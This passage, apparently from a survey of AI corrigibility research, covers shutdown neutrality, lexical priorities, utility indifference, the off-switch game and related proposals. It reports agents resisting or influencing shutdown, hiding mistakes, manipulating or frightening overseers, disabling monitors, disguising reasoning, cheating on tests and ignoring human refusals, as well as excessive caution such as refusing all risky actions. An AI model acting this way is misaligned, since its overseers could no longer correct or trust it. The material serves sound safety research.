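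A more important test was whether this training would affect choices between lotteries, which it had not included. In another 500 questions, the models could make a long trajectory more likely by accepting a lower score at each length. As in the earlier example of complying and resisting, doing so raised the expected score. An expected utility maximizer would therefore influence the shutdown time, and a neutral agent would not.

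| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing a long trajectory | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average chance of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The fall is evidence for Thornley's prediction that training for POST will also encourage Neutrality. More random choices alone can't explain it, because they would have moved both models toward 0.5, and both ended up well below that. This result is more informative than the one from an earlier version of the experiment, in which a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer in order to keep running. Training reduced how often that model did so from 91% to 47%, which is close to what random guessing would produce.

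The models are still far from satisfying Neutrality, which requires the chance of influencing shutdown to be zero. If Qwen's answers followed the probabilities in the table, it would give something up to influence shutdown in about three cases out of ten.

On control questions where influencing shutdown improved the score for each length, a neutral agent would influence it. Qwen usually did, but Llama still tended not to. Llama may therefore have learned partly to avoid influencing shutdown in general, instead of learning to ignore the probabilities of different lengths. That mistake might be good for safety, but it is not what the theory predicts. Both models are also small by current standards, and they only answered multiple-choice questions, so they had no opportunity to interfere with a real shutdown.

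### Does neutrality cost too much?

The usefulness score ignores how many more coins an agent could have collected by living longer. Thorstad argues that this hides a large safety tax, meaning the performance developers give up to make a system safer. In a maze where an agent can reach one coin in a short life, or 1,000 by pressing a button to extend its life, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 1,000 coins. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and collects about 500 on average. Both agents still get the highest possible usefulness score. Adding more coins to the long life makes the loss as large as we like.

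Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail for it, he will be richer if he hasn't paid. He forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Whether or not your windshield is smashed, you would rather have kept the $10, but you should still pay if paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely.

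Thornley replies that the car owner is wrong to refuse, because she would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep her money and have a smashed one. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a long life over a short one, so it is not acting against its own preferences. This shows that the agent is not reasoning badly, but Thorstad also questions whether we should want agents with such preferences. Cullen and colleagues accept that their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

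Part of the objection depends on the mazes, where agents choose definite lengths and so have to randomize. Under Neutrality+, an agent choosing between real-world lotteries can make long-term investments, and its developers can adjust the weight on each length. If early shutdown is unlikely whatever the agent does, they can put most of the weight on long lengths, and the agent should then perform about as well as an expected utility maximizer.

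A neutral agent can also protect itself from accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so being hit by a car does not count as being shut down sooner. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot will receive the signal at step 5 and can do one unit of work at each step before then. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has a 50% chance of doing all 4 units and a 50% chance of doing none, or 2 on average. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it loses one unit but is certain to do the other 3, so it waits.

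But the drawback remains when an agent's behaviour affects whether people shut it down, and it can be greater than in the maze. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 for its user by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running afterwards, it will earn another $100. Working gives it a 99% chance of continuing to run, while stealing gives it only a 1% chance. The user can expect $100 if the agent works and $3 if it steals. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $2 rather than $1 if it is shut down, and $102 rather than $101 if it keeps running. Changing how much weight the agent gives each case would not help, since stealing earns more in both.

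Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless in this way, but argues that people can correct them. An agent that steals will let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about obeying the law. If this reduces the value of stealing by $2 in each case, the agent will prefer to work. Developers would need to get only POST right on the first attempt, and could improve the agent's other preferences afterwards. This works if people notice the agent's early mistakes and can recover from them, but it helps less if a single reckless act could do irreversible damage.

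Whether neutrality is worth the lost performance depends on how likely agents would otherwise be to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is incomplete. Users can also recover some of that performance by choosing to keep a neutral agent running when they want the 1,000 coins. But they may have to notice the opportunity themselves. Unless they have trained the agent to keep them informed, it has no reason to make even a little effort to tell them what it could achieve by running longer.

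## Dropping continuity: safety goals with absolute priority

Thornley's neutral agents give up completeness, while other designs keep it and give up continuity. Under continuity, an agent that prefers B to A would accept some small enough chance of disaster to get B instead of A. A designer who wants safety to come before everything else may not want the agent to accept any such risk.

One goal has lexical priority over another if no gain on the lower goal can outweigh any loss on the higher one. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if their first letters are the same. Bales pointed out that an agent can violate continuity without suffering a guaranteed loss.

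### Utilities with two numbers

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent that obeys the three von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms other than continuity still ranks lotteries by expected utility, but each utility may be a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order, using later numbers only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out a simple case in which two numbers are enough. It assumes that there is one kind of unsafe outcome, that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery, and that continuity holds among the safe lotteries.

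A safe outcome then has utility (0, *u*), where *u* is its value for the task, and the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0). Averaging each number separately gives the utility of a plan:

| Plan | Chance of safety | Task value if safe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | (0, 2) |
| B | 1 | 5 | (0, 5) |
| C | 0.99 | 100 | (−0.01, 99) |

The agent ranks B first, A second and C, the unsafe outcome, last. C would still be last even if its task value were a million. Continuity fails because no mixture of B and C is exactly as good as A. B alone is better than A, but adding any chance of C makes it worse than A.

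Engineers can train agents using such rankings. *LPPG-RL* (2025), for example, presents a reinforcement learning method that first searches for changes to the agent's behaviour that respect the higher-priority goals, then works on the lower ones.

### Giving priority to the shutdown instruction

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply lexical priority to shutdown. ("Non-Archimedean" means that some differences in value are infinitely larger than others.) They treat shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn. Each of the robot's options combines a task result with either shutting down or staying on. They want three things:

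- If the human has told the robot to shut down, it never prefers an option in which it stays on.
- If the human has not, it never prefers an option in which it shuts down.
- Its ranking of task results does not depend on whether it shuts down, and its ranking of shutting down and staying on does not depend on the task.

Under standard assumptions, the last condition makes utility additive, so the robot's utility is one number for its on-off status plus another for the task result.

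Suppose task results are worth between 0 and 10. If staying on is worth an extra 20, the robot will stay on when the human tells it to shut down. If shutting down is worth an extra 20, it will shut down when nobody has asked. If neither is worth anything extra, it will choose whichever comes with the better task result. No fixed pair of bonuses works, so the robot can't be both shutdownable and useful.

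The conflict disappears if the value of shutting down depends on the instruction. If the robot gets a bonus of 15 for doing as the human says, whether that means shutting down or staying on, then obeying is worth at least 15 and disobeying at most 10. But with three tasks at stake, disobeying could be worth 30, so the bonus has to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but it would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 2 equals infinity plus 9 and the robot would value bad work as much as good.

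Two-number utilities solve this problem. Obeying is worth (1, *t*) and disobeying is worth (0, *t*), where *t* is the total value of the tasks. The robot obeys however large a *t* it could get by disobeying, and among the options in which it obeys, it prefers the one with the highest *t*.

Benavoli and colleagues warn that a robot may not learn this ranking from examples of human preferences. If the examples don't record the human's instruction, the robot will learn whichever preference is more common and try to cause or prevent shutdown accordingly. Even if they do record it, there may be too few examples for the robot to learn that the instruction matters in the same way for every task. A more basic difficulty is that a large enough finite bonus would fit any finite set of comparisons just as well as lexical priority. The researchers therefore suggest building in the top level and learning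 only the task values.

But their model takes the human's instruction as given. Suppose the robot has made a mistake and knows that its user will shut it down on finding out. It will obey whatever the user says, so the first number is 1 whether or not it hides the mistake. Its choice then depends on the second number, and if it can do more work by staying on, it will hide the mistake. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate its button later. Thornley's First Theorem does not assume continuity, so it covers lexical agents too.

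A designer could avoid the theorem's conclusion by making non-interference the top goal. This would answer one objection to training an aversion to interference, which is that a big enough opportunity can outweigh the aversion. The designer would still have to define interference broadly enough to include hiding mistakes.

### Nayebi's five goals

Nayebi proposes a design with several safety goals. In the basic version, the agent can act at once, ask a human for approval and wait, or switch itself off. It has five separate scores, listed here from the highest priority to the lowest:

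1. Deference: 1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Access to the switch: a penalty for changing the probability that the off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing what the agent could achieve on a range of other measures.
5. The task: an ordinary reward that cannot go above or below fixed limits.

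The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores. Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy always waits for approval, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum, and only then pursues the task. For example, if the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. If the smallest penalty were 0.001, the weight on low impact would have to exceed 2,000.

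Such an agent asks permission for everything, so its actions are only as good as its overseer's decisions. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2 and switching off is worth −1. If the human approves every request, the agent will do harm every time while remaining perfectly corrigible.

A real agent would have to learn its scores and would plan imperfectly. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

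C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

The planning error is how much expected score the agent loses by planning badly. The model error is the largest difference between the learned total and the true total in any situation. C depends on the weights and is about 11 in the example. If both errors are 0.001, the probability of failure is at most about 5.5%.

Nayebi concludes that the remaining problem is the ordinary machine learning one of estimating the scores well. This version of it is demanding, because the total score in the example can vary by more than 150 points, and the estimate must be right to within 0.001 even in situations unlike any in training.

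The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. An agent that adds up its scores over time might break a rule once to score better on it later, so the proof requires the agent to care little about the future. Nayebi says the agent must value the next round at most a third as much as the present one, unless the designer also clips the rewards. But the theorem's conditions require it to value the next round less than a ninth as much, because the margin protecting the low-impact goal has to exceed a quantity that grows with the sum of all the weights, three of which are larger than that goal's own.

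The bound also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Even if clipping allowed the agent to value each round 90% as much as the one before, the bound for 100 rounds would be about 340,000 times the bound for one. Unless the errors were tiny, the 100-round bound would be far above 100%, so it would guarantee nothing.

The many-round version also covers agents that create other agents, if they copy their five goals exactly. An adversary might overwrite those goals, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could check if a modified agent will misbehave. No algorithm can do this for every agent and environment. Given any computer program, one could build an agent that misbehaves if the program stops and does nothing otherwise. A perfect checker could then determine whether any given program will stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

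Nayebi also proves that an efficient randomized check is possible for a fixed number of steps without the owner revealing the agent's inner workings. A check of 1,000 steps would miss an agent that waits until step 1,001 to misbehave, so overseers would have to keep repeating the check.

### Are large finite weights enough?

*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of this work for a wider audience, stresses that the designer must combine the goals lexicographically, "not merely linearly". The theorems, however, use a weighted sum, and an agent that maximizes the expected value of that sum satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, including continuity. Nayebi's no-go proposition also covers any discounted sum of rewards, so it would apply to this design if the agent could rewire its rewards.

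Finite weights can still produce the same choices as lexical priority. Suppose an agent multiplies the probability of safety by 1,000 and adds a task reward between 0 and 10:

| Safer option | More useful option | Weighted scores | Weighted choice | Lexical choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% safe, reward 0 | 94% safe, reward 10 | 990 and 950 | Safer | Safer |
| 99% safe, reward 0 | 98.5% safe, reward 10 | 990 and 995 | More useful | Safer |

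The two methods always agree when the difference in safety is more than one percentage point, because that difference then outweighs the whole range of the task reward. If the top score has only a few possible values and the agent knows which one each action will get, as with asking for permission, a modest weight is enough to reproduce the lexical choice. If the probabilities can be arbitrarily close, no finite weight will always do so. The task reward must also be bounded, since otherwise a large enough reward could outweigh any difference in safety.

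### When every action carries a tiny risk

We may not want the lexical choice in the second row of the table. Benavoli and colleagues imagine a robot whose rule against killing has priority over its user's requests. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot may refuse to drive to fetch a coffee.

Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses a similar case in which you could drive to a pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache. If the drive has a one in 10 million chance of killing someone, its utility is (−0.0000001, 0), while leaving the friend in pain has utility (0, −1). Lexical priority requires you to stay at home, however many headaches the drive would relieve.

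Besides causing excessive caution, absolute priority can leave the lower goals with almost no influence. They matter only when options tie exactly on the top goal, and options that involve any uncertainty will almost never do so. In the discussion of Nayebi's summary, a reader objects that a lexical agent will in practice consider only its first priority.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who believes in lexical priority has to choose among three unattractive positions. The top goal could forbid every action that carries any risk of violating it, which would rule out nearly everything. It could forbid only actions that are certain to violate it, in which case it would hardly ever apply. Or it could forbid actions whose risk exceeds some threshold, so that other goals can justify risks below that threshold.

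Suppose the threshold is 1%, and an agent can take two useful actions with independent risks of 0.6% each. Either action is permissible alone, but doing both is forbidden because their combined risk is about 1.2%. Applying the threshold to everything the agent does over its lifetime would remove this inconsistency, but the agent would eventually use up the 1%. Even if each action's risk is only one in 100,000, an agent that takes a million such actions is almost certain to cause at least one violation.

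Huemer points out that a similar rule for criminal trials would make the standard of proof depend on which earlier trials the jurors had sat on. Two copies of an AI agent could likewise face different safety standards because one had been running longer.

Thresholds can also violate independence. An agent that picks the most useful plan with a risk of at most 1% will reject a plan worth 10 with a 2% risk in favour of a safe plan worth 5. If a coin toss will decide whether its chosen plan goes ahead, the risk of the first plan falls to 1%, so the agent chooses it. But if the toss lets the plan go ahead, the risk is 2% again, and the agent will wish it had chosen the safe plan. Shakerinava and colleagues note that under constraints like this, the best policy may depend on where the agent starts and may have to be randomized. With lexical priority and enough discounting of the future, some deterministic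 policy is best from every starting point.

Another reply is to treat nearly equal safety scores as ties. Suppose an agent ignores differences of less than one percentage point, and has three options:

| Option | Chance of safety | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.0% | 1 |
| B | 98.4% | 2 |
| C | 97.8% | 3 |

When the agent compares the options in pairs, it prefers B to A and C to B, because each of those pairs ties on safety. But it prefers A to C, because C is 1.2 points less safe, so its preferences are circular. Rounding scores to the nearest whole percent would prevent the cycle, but the agent would then treat 98.51% and 99.49% as equal, yet refuse to go from 98.51% to 98.49% whatever the gain on other goals.

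We might instead ignore very unlikely outcomes. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Smith explains that it does this by leaving such outcomes out of the decision, but he objects that the answer then depends on how we describe the outcomes.

Suppose we ignore any outcome less likely than one in 5 million, and a friend takes one pill at random from a pile of 10 million identical-looking painkillers, ten of which are poisoned. If we count "my friend takes a poisoned pill" as one outcome, its probability is one in a million and we can't ignore it. If we count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million and we ignore all ten. If we also count each harmless pill separately, we ignore every possible outcome and have nothing left to base a decision on.

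Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough to call for a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver calls for one, while picking a poisoned pill at random does not. These answers stay the same however finely we divide the outcomes, but the rule would forbid giving the friend a pill even if only one in 10 million were poisoned. It could also be dangerous for engineers to follow, since many of the accidents they most want to prevent are abnormal in this sense.

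A more promising reply is to choose a top goal that the agent can be certain of meeting. Huemer allows that this might work in principle but doubts that it rescues any widely held moral theory. Benavoli and colleagues think that obeying a shutdown instruction is a much clearer goal than not killing, provided that someone or something else can deal with the consequences, as a pilot can when an autopilot switches off.

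Nayebi similarly replies to the reader that the four safety goals are tests of the agent's next step, not long-term aims. An agent can know whether it has asked for permission, but it can be less sure about its impact. The reader remained worried about how to build an AI that judges its safety goals so short-sightedly. A goal about the agent's own next step also gives it no reason to prevent later failures that it can foresee.

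Huemer prefers to abandon lexical priority and give every consideration a finite weight, multiplied by the probability that it applies. For an AI agent, this means returning to continuity and choosing how much risk a good result is worth. With the weight of 1,000 used above, the agent would accept up to one extra percentage point of risk for the best possible task result. With a weight of a million, it would accept up to one extra chance in 100,000.

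## Keeping expected utility: changing the agent's goal or information

Engineers can also keep the agent maximizing expected utility but change what it values or believes. One approach is to make being switched off worth exactly as much to the agent as running, so that it has no reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Another is to have the agent treat a press as good evidence that it should stop, which gives it a reason to protect the button.

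### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard who watches an AI with a finger on a detonator. A clever AI that planned to misbehave would first take control of the explosives or the guard. If it didn't care whether the explosives went off, it wouldn't bother, and the guard could still stop it. Armstrong's method leaves the AI's goals alone except for a correction to the value of destruction. Applied to shutdown, it is

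corrected value of shutdown = value of shutdown + (expected value of running − expected value of shutdown)

Suppose running is worth 10 to an agent and shutting down is worth 2. Adding a correction of 8 to the value of shutting down makes both worth 10, so the agent is indifferent to how likely a shutdown is. The designers don't need to understand why running is worth 10, because the agent can calculate the correction itself. However, Armstrong warned that leaving this to the agent could be dangerous.

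If the designers fix the correction in advance, it soon stops working. Suppose a setback cuts the value of running to 4. Shutting down is still worth 10, so the agent now wants someone to press the button. If it can raise the chance of a press from 5% to 95% at a cost of 1, its options are worth

Leave the button alone: 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 4.3

Cause a press: 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.7

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that ran a car factory. It got a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people pressed a button to end petrol production. After that, its best option was to build electric cars, for a reward of 1 each. The agent could also spend a tenth of its capacity on lobbying people to press the button later or sooner, and it lobbied for delay. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 2, the lobbying stopped.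 At 2.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier press. The designers would have to find the right reward before starting the agent, because if they waited until they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about what the reward should be.

Holtman credits Armstrong with the idea of having the agent calculate the correction when the button is pressed. With this change, shutting down after the setback in the earlier example would be worth 4, the same as running.

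### Acting as if nobody will press the button

Updating the correction creates a different problem. Let V be what a plan is worth if nobody presses the button, and let *q* be the chance of a press. The correction makes the plan worth V after a press as well, so its expected value is

(1 − *q*)V + *q*V = V

The chance of a press no longer affects the agent's choices, so it behaves as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate this with a coin toss. An agent that gets a fixed reward if the coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't reduce that reward. Similarly, an indifferent agent would bet 1,000 to win 1 that nobody will press its button, even if a press were almost certain.

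The agent also has no reason to prepare for a shutdown. Suppose it runs machinery that will explode if it stops suddenly, so that shutting down is worth −50 instead of 2. The correction rises from 8 to 60, shutting down still counts as 10, and the agent won't give up even a little utility to make the machinery safe. This happens because the correction subtracts the value of shutdown, which cancels out any loss from a shutdown going badly. *Utility indifference*, a web entry with the same title as Armstrong's paper, credits this kind of objection to Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein.

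Some versions of the correction reward the agent for frightening people. Suppose the agent calculates V by averaging over the cases in which nobody presses the button. It can keep a sure 10 or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 15 and a 90% chance of 4, which is worth 5.1 on average. If it arranges to frighten people into pressing the button whenever it loses, the average includes only the cases in which it wins, so the gamble counts as 15 and the agent takes it. MIRI's *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes this problem.

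It also matters when the agent calculates the correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an agent that calculates it only when it reaches a place where people can press its shutdown button. If the agent expects a utility of 10 from a route that avoids this place and 8 from a route that goes through it, the correction makes a shutdown there worth only 8, so the agent will take the route that avoids it.

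*Human Control* (2023) describes an improvement called causal indifference, in which the agent evaluates its plans as if something outside its control determined whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent imagines that a fair coin determines this, and that the work of making the machinery safe subtracts 1 from its utility in either case. Doing nothing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20, and making the machinery safe is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so the agent makes it safe. It gains nothing by frightening people, because that doesn't affect the imaginary coin. But it still has no incentive to tell people what they need to know to decide whether to press the button.

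Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a related method that uses real events. A robot is supposed to give wristbands only to adults as they arrive at a concert, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Because people check only 1% of its decisions, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. The remedy is to reward the robot only for drinks served to customers whose ID a person has checked, with 1 for an adult and −1 for a minor. The robot can't influence which customers people check or how old they are, so it does best by giving wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are adults.

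Holtman proves that an agent with an updated correction can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions, including the one about successors, in a large class of worlds that contain nothing hostile enough to break its safety features. But Holtman later found a case where an agent meets all five conditions and is still less corrigible than we would like.

### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent has no reason to resist being switched off, but it has no reason to keep its off-switch working either. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a way to give an agent such a reason. In its model, a robot tries to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what she wants. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

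Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If she always knows which it is, the robot's options are worth

Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switch off: 0

Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A robot that doesn't want to harm a perfectly rational human will let her decide whether to switch it off, because she will do so only if its planned action would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot never does worse by deferring to her in this way. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

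If she judges correctly only with probability *p*, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10*p* + 0.4 × (−20)(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 8

This is better than switching off only if *p* is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. A robot that is more confident in the action would otherwise act instead of switching off, and it needs a better judge before it will defer:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Accuracy needed for the robot to defer |
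|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 57% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 82% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 98% |

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off-switch to a toddler it was taking to preschool.

People may be less likely to make mistakes when more is at stake. To model this, the researchers suppose that the human approves an action worth *U* with probability

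1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, she approves the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, so she is right about 79% of the time overall. Deferring to her is worth about 3.4. If she were right 79% of the time whichever kind of action it was, deferring would be worth only 3.1.

A robot made as uncertain as possible would always defer, but it would propose worse actions because it would ignore much of what it knows. In the researchers' calculations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Giving it a stronger incentive to defer reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

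### When the robot stops deferring

A robot may become less uncertain as it learns what someone wants, which moves it down the table and means it needs an ever better judge. Eventually it may be able to predict her answers, so that asking her teaches it nothing. If it has already taken her likely refusal into account and still expects the action to do more good than harm, it will ignore her when she says no.

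MIRI's researchers worry that an agent could work out what it would eventually learn from people and then ignore them when they try to point out mistakes in how it learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off-switch and consult those sources before deciding whether to act.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can be enough to stop a robot from deferring. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is therefore worth 40 on average, and deferring to Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always reliable. If there is a chance ε that her answer is the opposite of what she really wants, deferring is worth

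0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

If ε is more than about 1.2%, Rob will book without asking. An error rate that high seems plausible, since Rob might mishear Alice, and people sometimes lie about their preferences or deceive themselves.

Rob may still be willing to listen to Alice, but if ε is 2% and she says no, he will calculate that the hotel is still worth about 2.8 to her on average and book it anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened deferring to gathering free information, but deferring also requires the agent to accept the answer, which it could ignore if it were only gathering information.

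Whether Rob is right to ignore Alice depends on Rob's initial beliefs about her. The off-switch game was meant to make robots safe even if designers couldn't specify exactly what people want. Neth argues that designers would instead have to give the robot the right initial beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard.

The robot may not always value information either. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Correct updating can be computationally infeasible, so a realistic agent should allow for some chance of error. Neth explains that such an agent can sometimes rationally refuse to learn.

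*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which the human and the AI know different things. It finds that the AI sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational and both play optimally. Letting them exchange limited information never lowers their expected payoff, but it can make the AI defer less often.

Some of this disobedience would benefit people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a finding by Milli and colleagues that, when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that infers what they want can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally. But the agent needs a good model of their preferences to do this, and people want an off-switch partly in case it lacks one.

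Another difficulty is that people's preferences may be incomplete. Suppose a manager has a preferential gap between refunding a customer immediately and asking to inspect the product first, and picks each about half the time. A robot that assumes she must prefer one will count her as right only about half the time, which is below the 57% needed in the first example. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people who have to choose between options they can't compare will look imperfectly rational to a robot, because they may choose differently when the same options come up again. Developers often create this situation when they train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. The researchers conclude that robots should allow for incomplete preferences in the people they learn from.

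### A shutdown request as evidence

Thorstad uses the idea behind the off-switch game to challenge Thornley's conclusion from the First Theorem. In Thorstad's enriched model, a human may ask the agent to shut down before the agent decides whether to interfere with its button. The request could change the agent's choice in two ways.

One way a shutdown request can work is by changing what the agent believes. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 10 to running normally, 2 to shutting down, and −1,000 to a catastrophe. If the request convinces it that running has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected utility of running is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = −40.5, so the agent prefers to shut down. It would prefer this at any chance above about 0.8%.

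This agent can satisfy all of Thornley's premises. It is willing to interfere with its shutdown button, but now it would rather someone pressed the button. Thornley wants agents that don't try to cause a press, but Thorstad sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging people to shut it down when it would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

The other way is through a preference for obeying, like that of Thorstad's dog. An agent with this preference might not object to interfering with its button until it receives a request.

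Both replies depend on what the agent values. If an agent cares only about making paperclips, a request might lead it to conclude that its plans will be terrible for people, but it has no reason to stop unless it also expects that continuing would produce fewer paperclips. Even an agent that cares about people has reason to stop only if it considers the person making the request a good enough judge, so Neth's objection applies here too.

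Thorstad points out that predictions of catastrophic resistance to shutdown also rest on assumptions about values. But developers who want to rely on an agent's respect for requests need evidence for their assumption too, and the enriched model includes no method for giving the agent the right values.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to make an agent accept changes to its goal, including shutdown, without first teaching it to care about people. The designers give the agent a free option to refuse any update. They reward each action according to how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates, whether or not it does refuse, and add a small bonus for accepting them.

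In one of Hudson's examples, an agent wants to reach a target, but the direct path crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can make a detour to press a button that prevents such requests. With illustrative values and a bonus of 0.1, its options might be worth

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Direct path, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
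| Detour, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent takes the direct path and accepts any request to shut down. It has no incentive to cause a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives. The agent also maximizes only the reward for its current action, so it doesn't protect its goal in order to earn more later. The predictions behind that reward include long-term results, so the agent can still make long-term plans.

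Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal that doesn't place value on which goals the agent has. Until someone requests an update, the agent does as well as it would have with its original goal, assuming the world reacts to its actions and not to its goal.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When Hudson gave them the ordinary goal and told them they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time. This fits the theory, since the transformation is meant to make an agent accept correction and does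 not improve its original goal.

An agent with a transformed goal could still do serious damage before anyone corrects it. It could also block its update channel as a side effect of another action, and it has no reason to avoid this if doing so doesn't lower its expected utility. Hudson extends the method to agents that build other agents, but the extension assumes the designers know which actions would create agents that resist correction.

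### Agents that want to be shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown an AI's only final goal. It argues that developers might be able to instil this goal with reinforcement learning, and that the AI would lack some of the usual incentives for dangerous behaviour. The goal could also serve as a trip wire. If the AI became able to escape its restrictions, it might do so to shut itself down, and its developers would discover the ability before the AI did anything worse with it.

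Such an AI will do useful work only if working is its easiest way to get shut down. If a task takes 5 units of effort and a threat that frightens people into shutting it down takes 3, it will make the threat. Soares and colleagues raised this problem of manipulation, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that their own proposal can overcome it. Developers would have to keep honest work easier than any harmful alternative, even as the AI became better at finding alternatives.

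## Satisficers, quantilizers and the power-seeking theorems

An expected utility maximizer will take an extreme option for even a small gain in expected utility. Engineers could instead build an agent that has a utility function but does not always maximize its expected value.

### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some threshold. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Suppose an AI trades stocks for a client, and its utility is the profit it makes. Buying an index fund earns 5, picking shares carefully earns 8, and a scheme that crashes the market earns 1,000. A maximizer would crash the market. A satisficer with a threshold of 7 would accept either the crash or the careful picking.

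If a satisficer has two plans that meet its profit threshold, and one of them crashes the market, the threshold doesn't determine which it chooses. If it picks at random, it crashes the market half the time. With 99 plans that cause a crash and one that doesn't, it would do so 99% of the time. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, the result depends on its search order. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because a minimum profit can exclude unprofitable plans but not extreme ones.

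A satisficer might also build a maximizer to trade for it, since maximizing is a very effective way to get above a threshold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) raises this objection.

Giving an agent a goal that it can fully achieve is a different idea, and it does not stop the agent from maximizing. If the agent gets a utility of 1 when its client earns at least 7 and 0 otherwise, it will maximize the probability of the client earning at least 7. It might then take drastic steps to raise that probability from 99% to 99.9%.

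### Quantilizers

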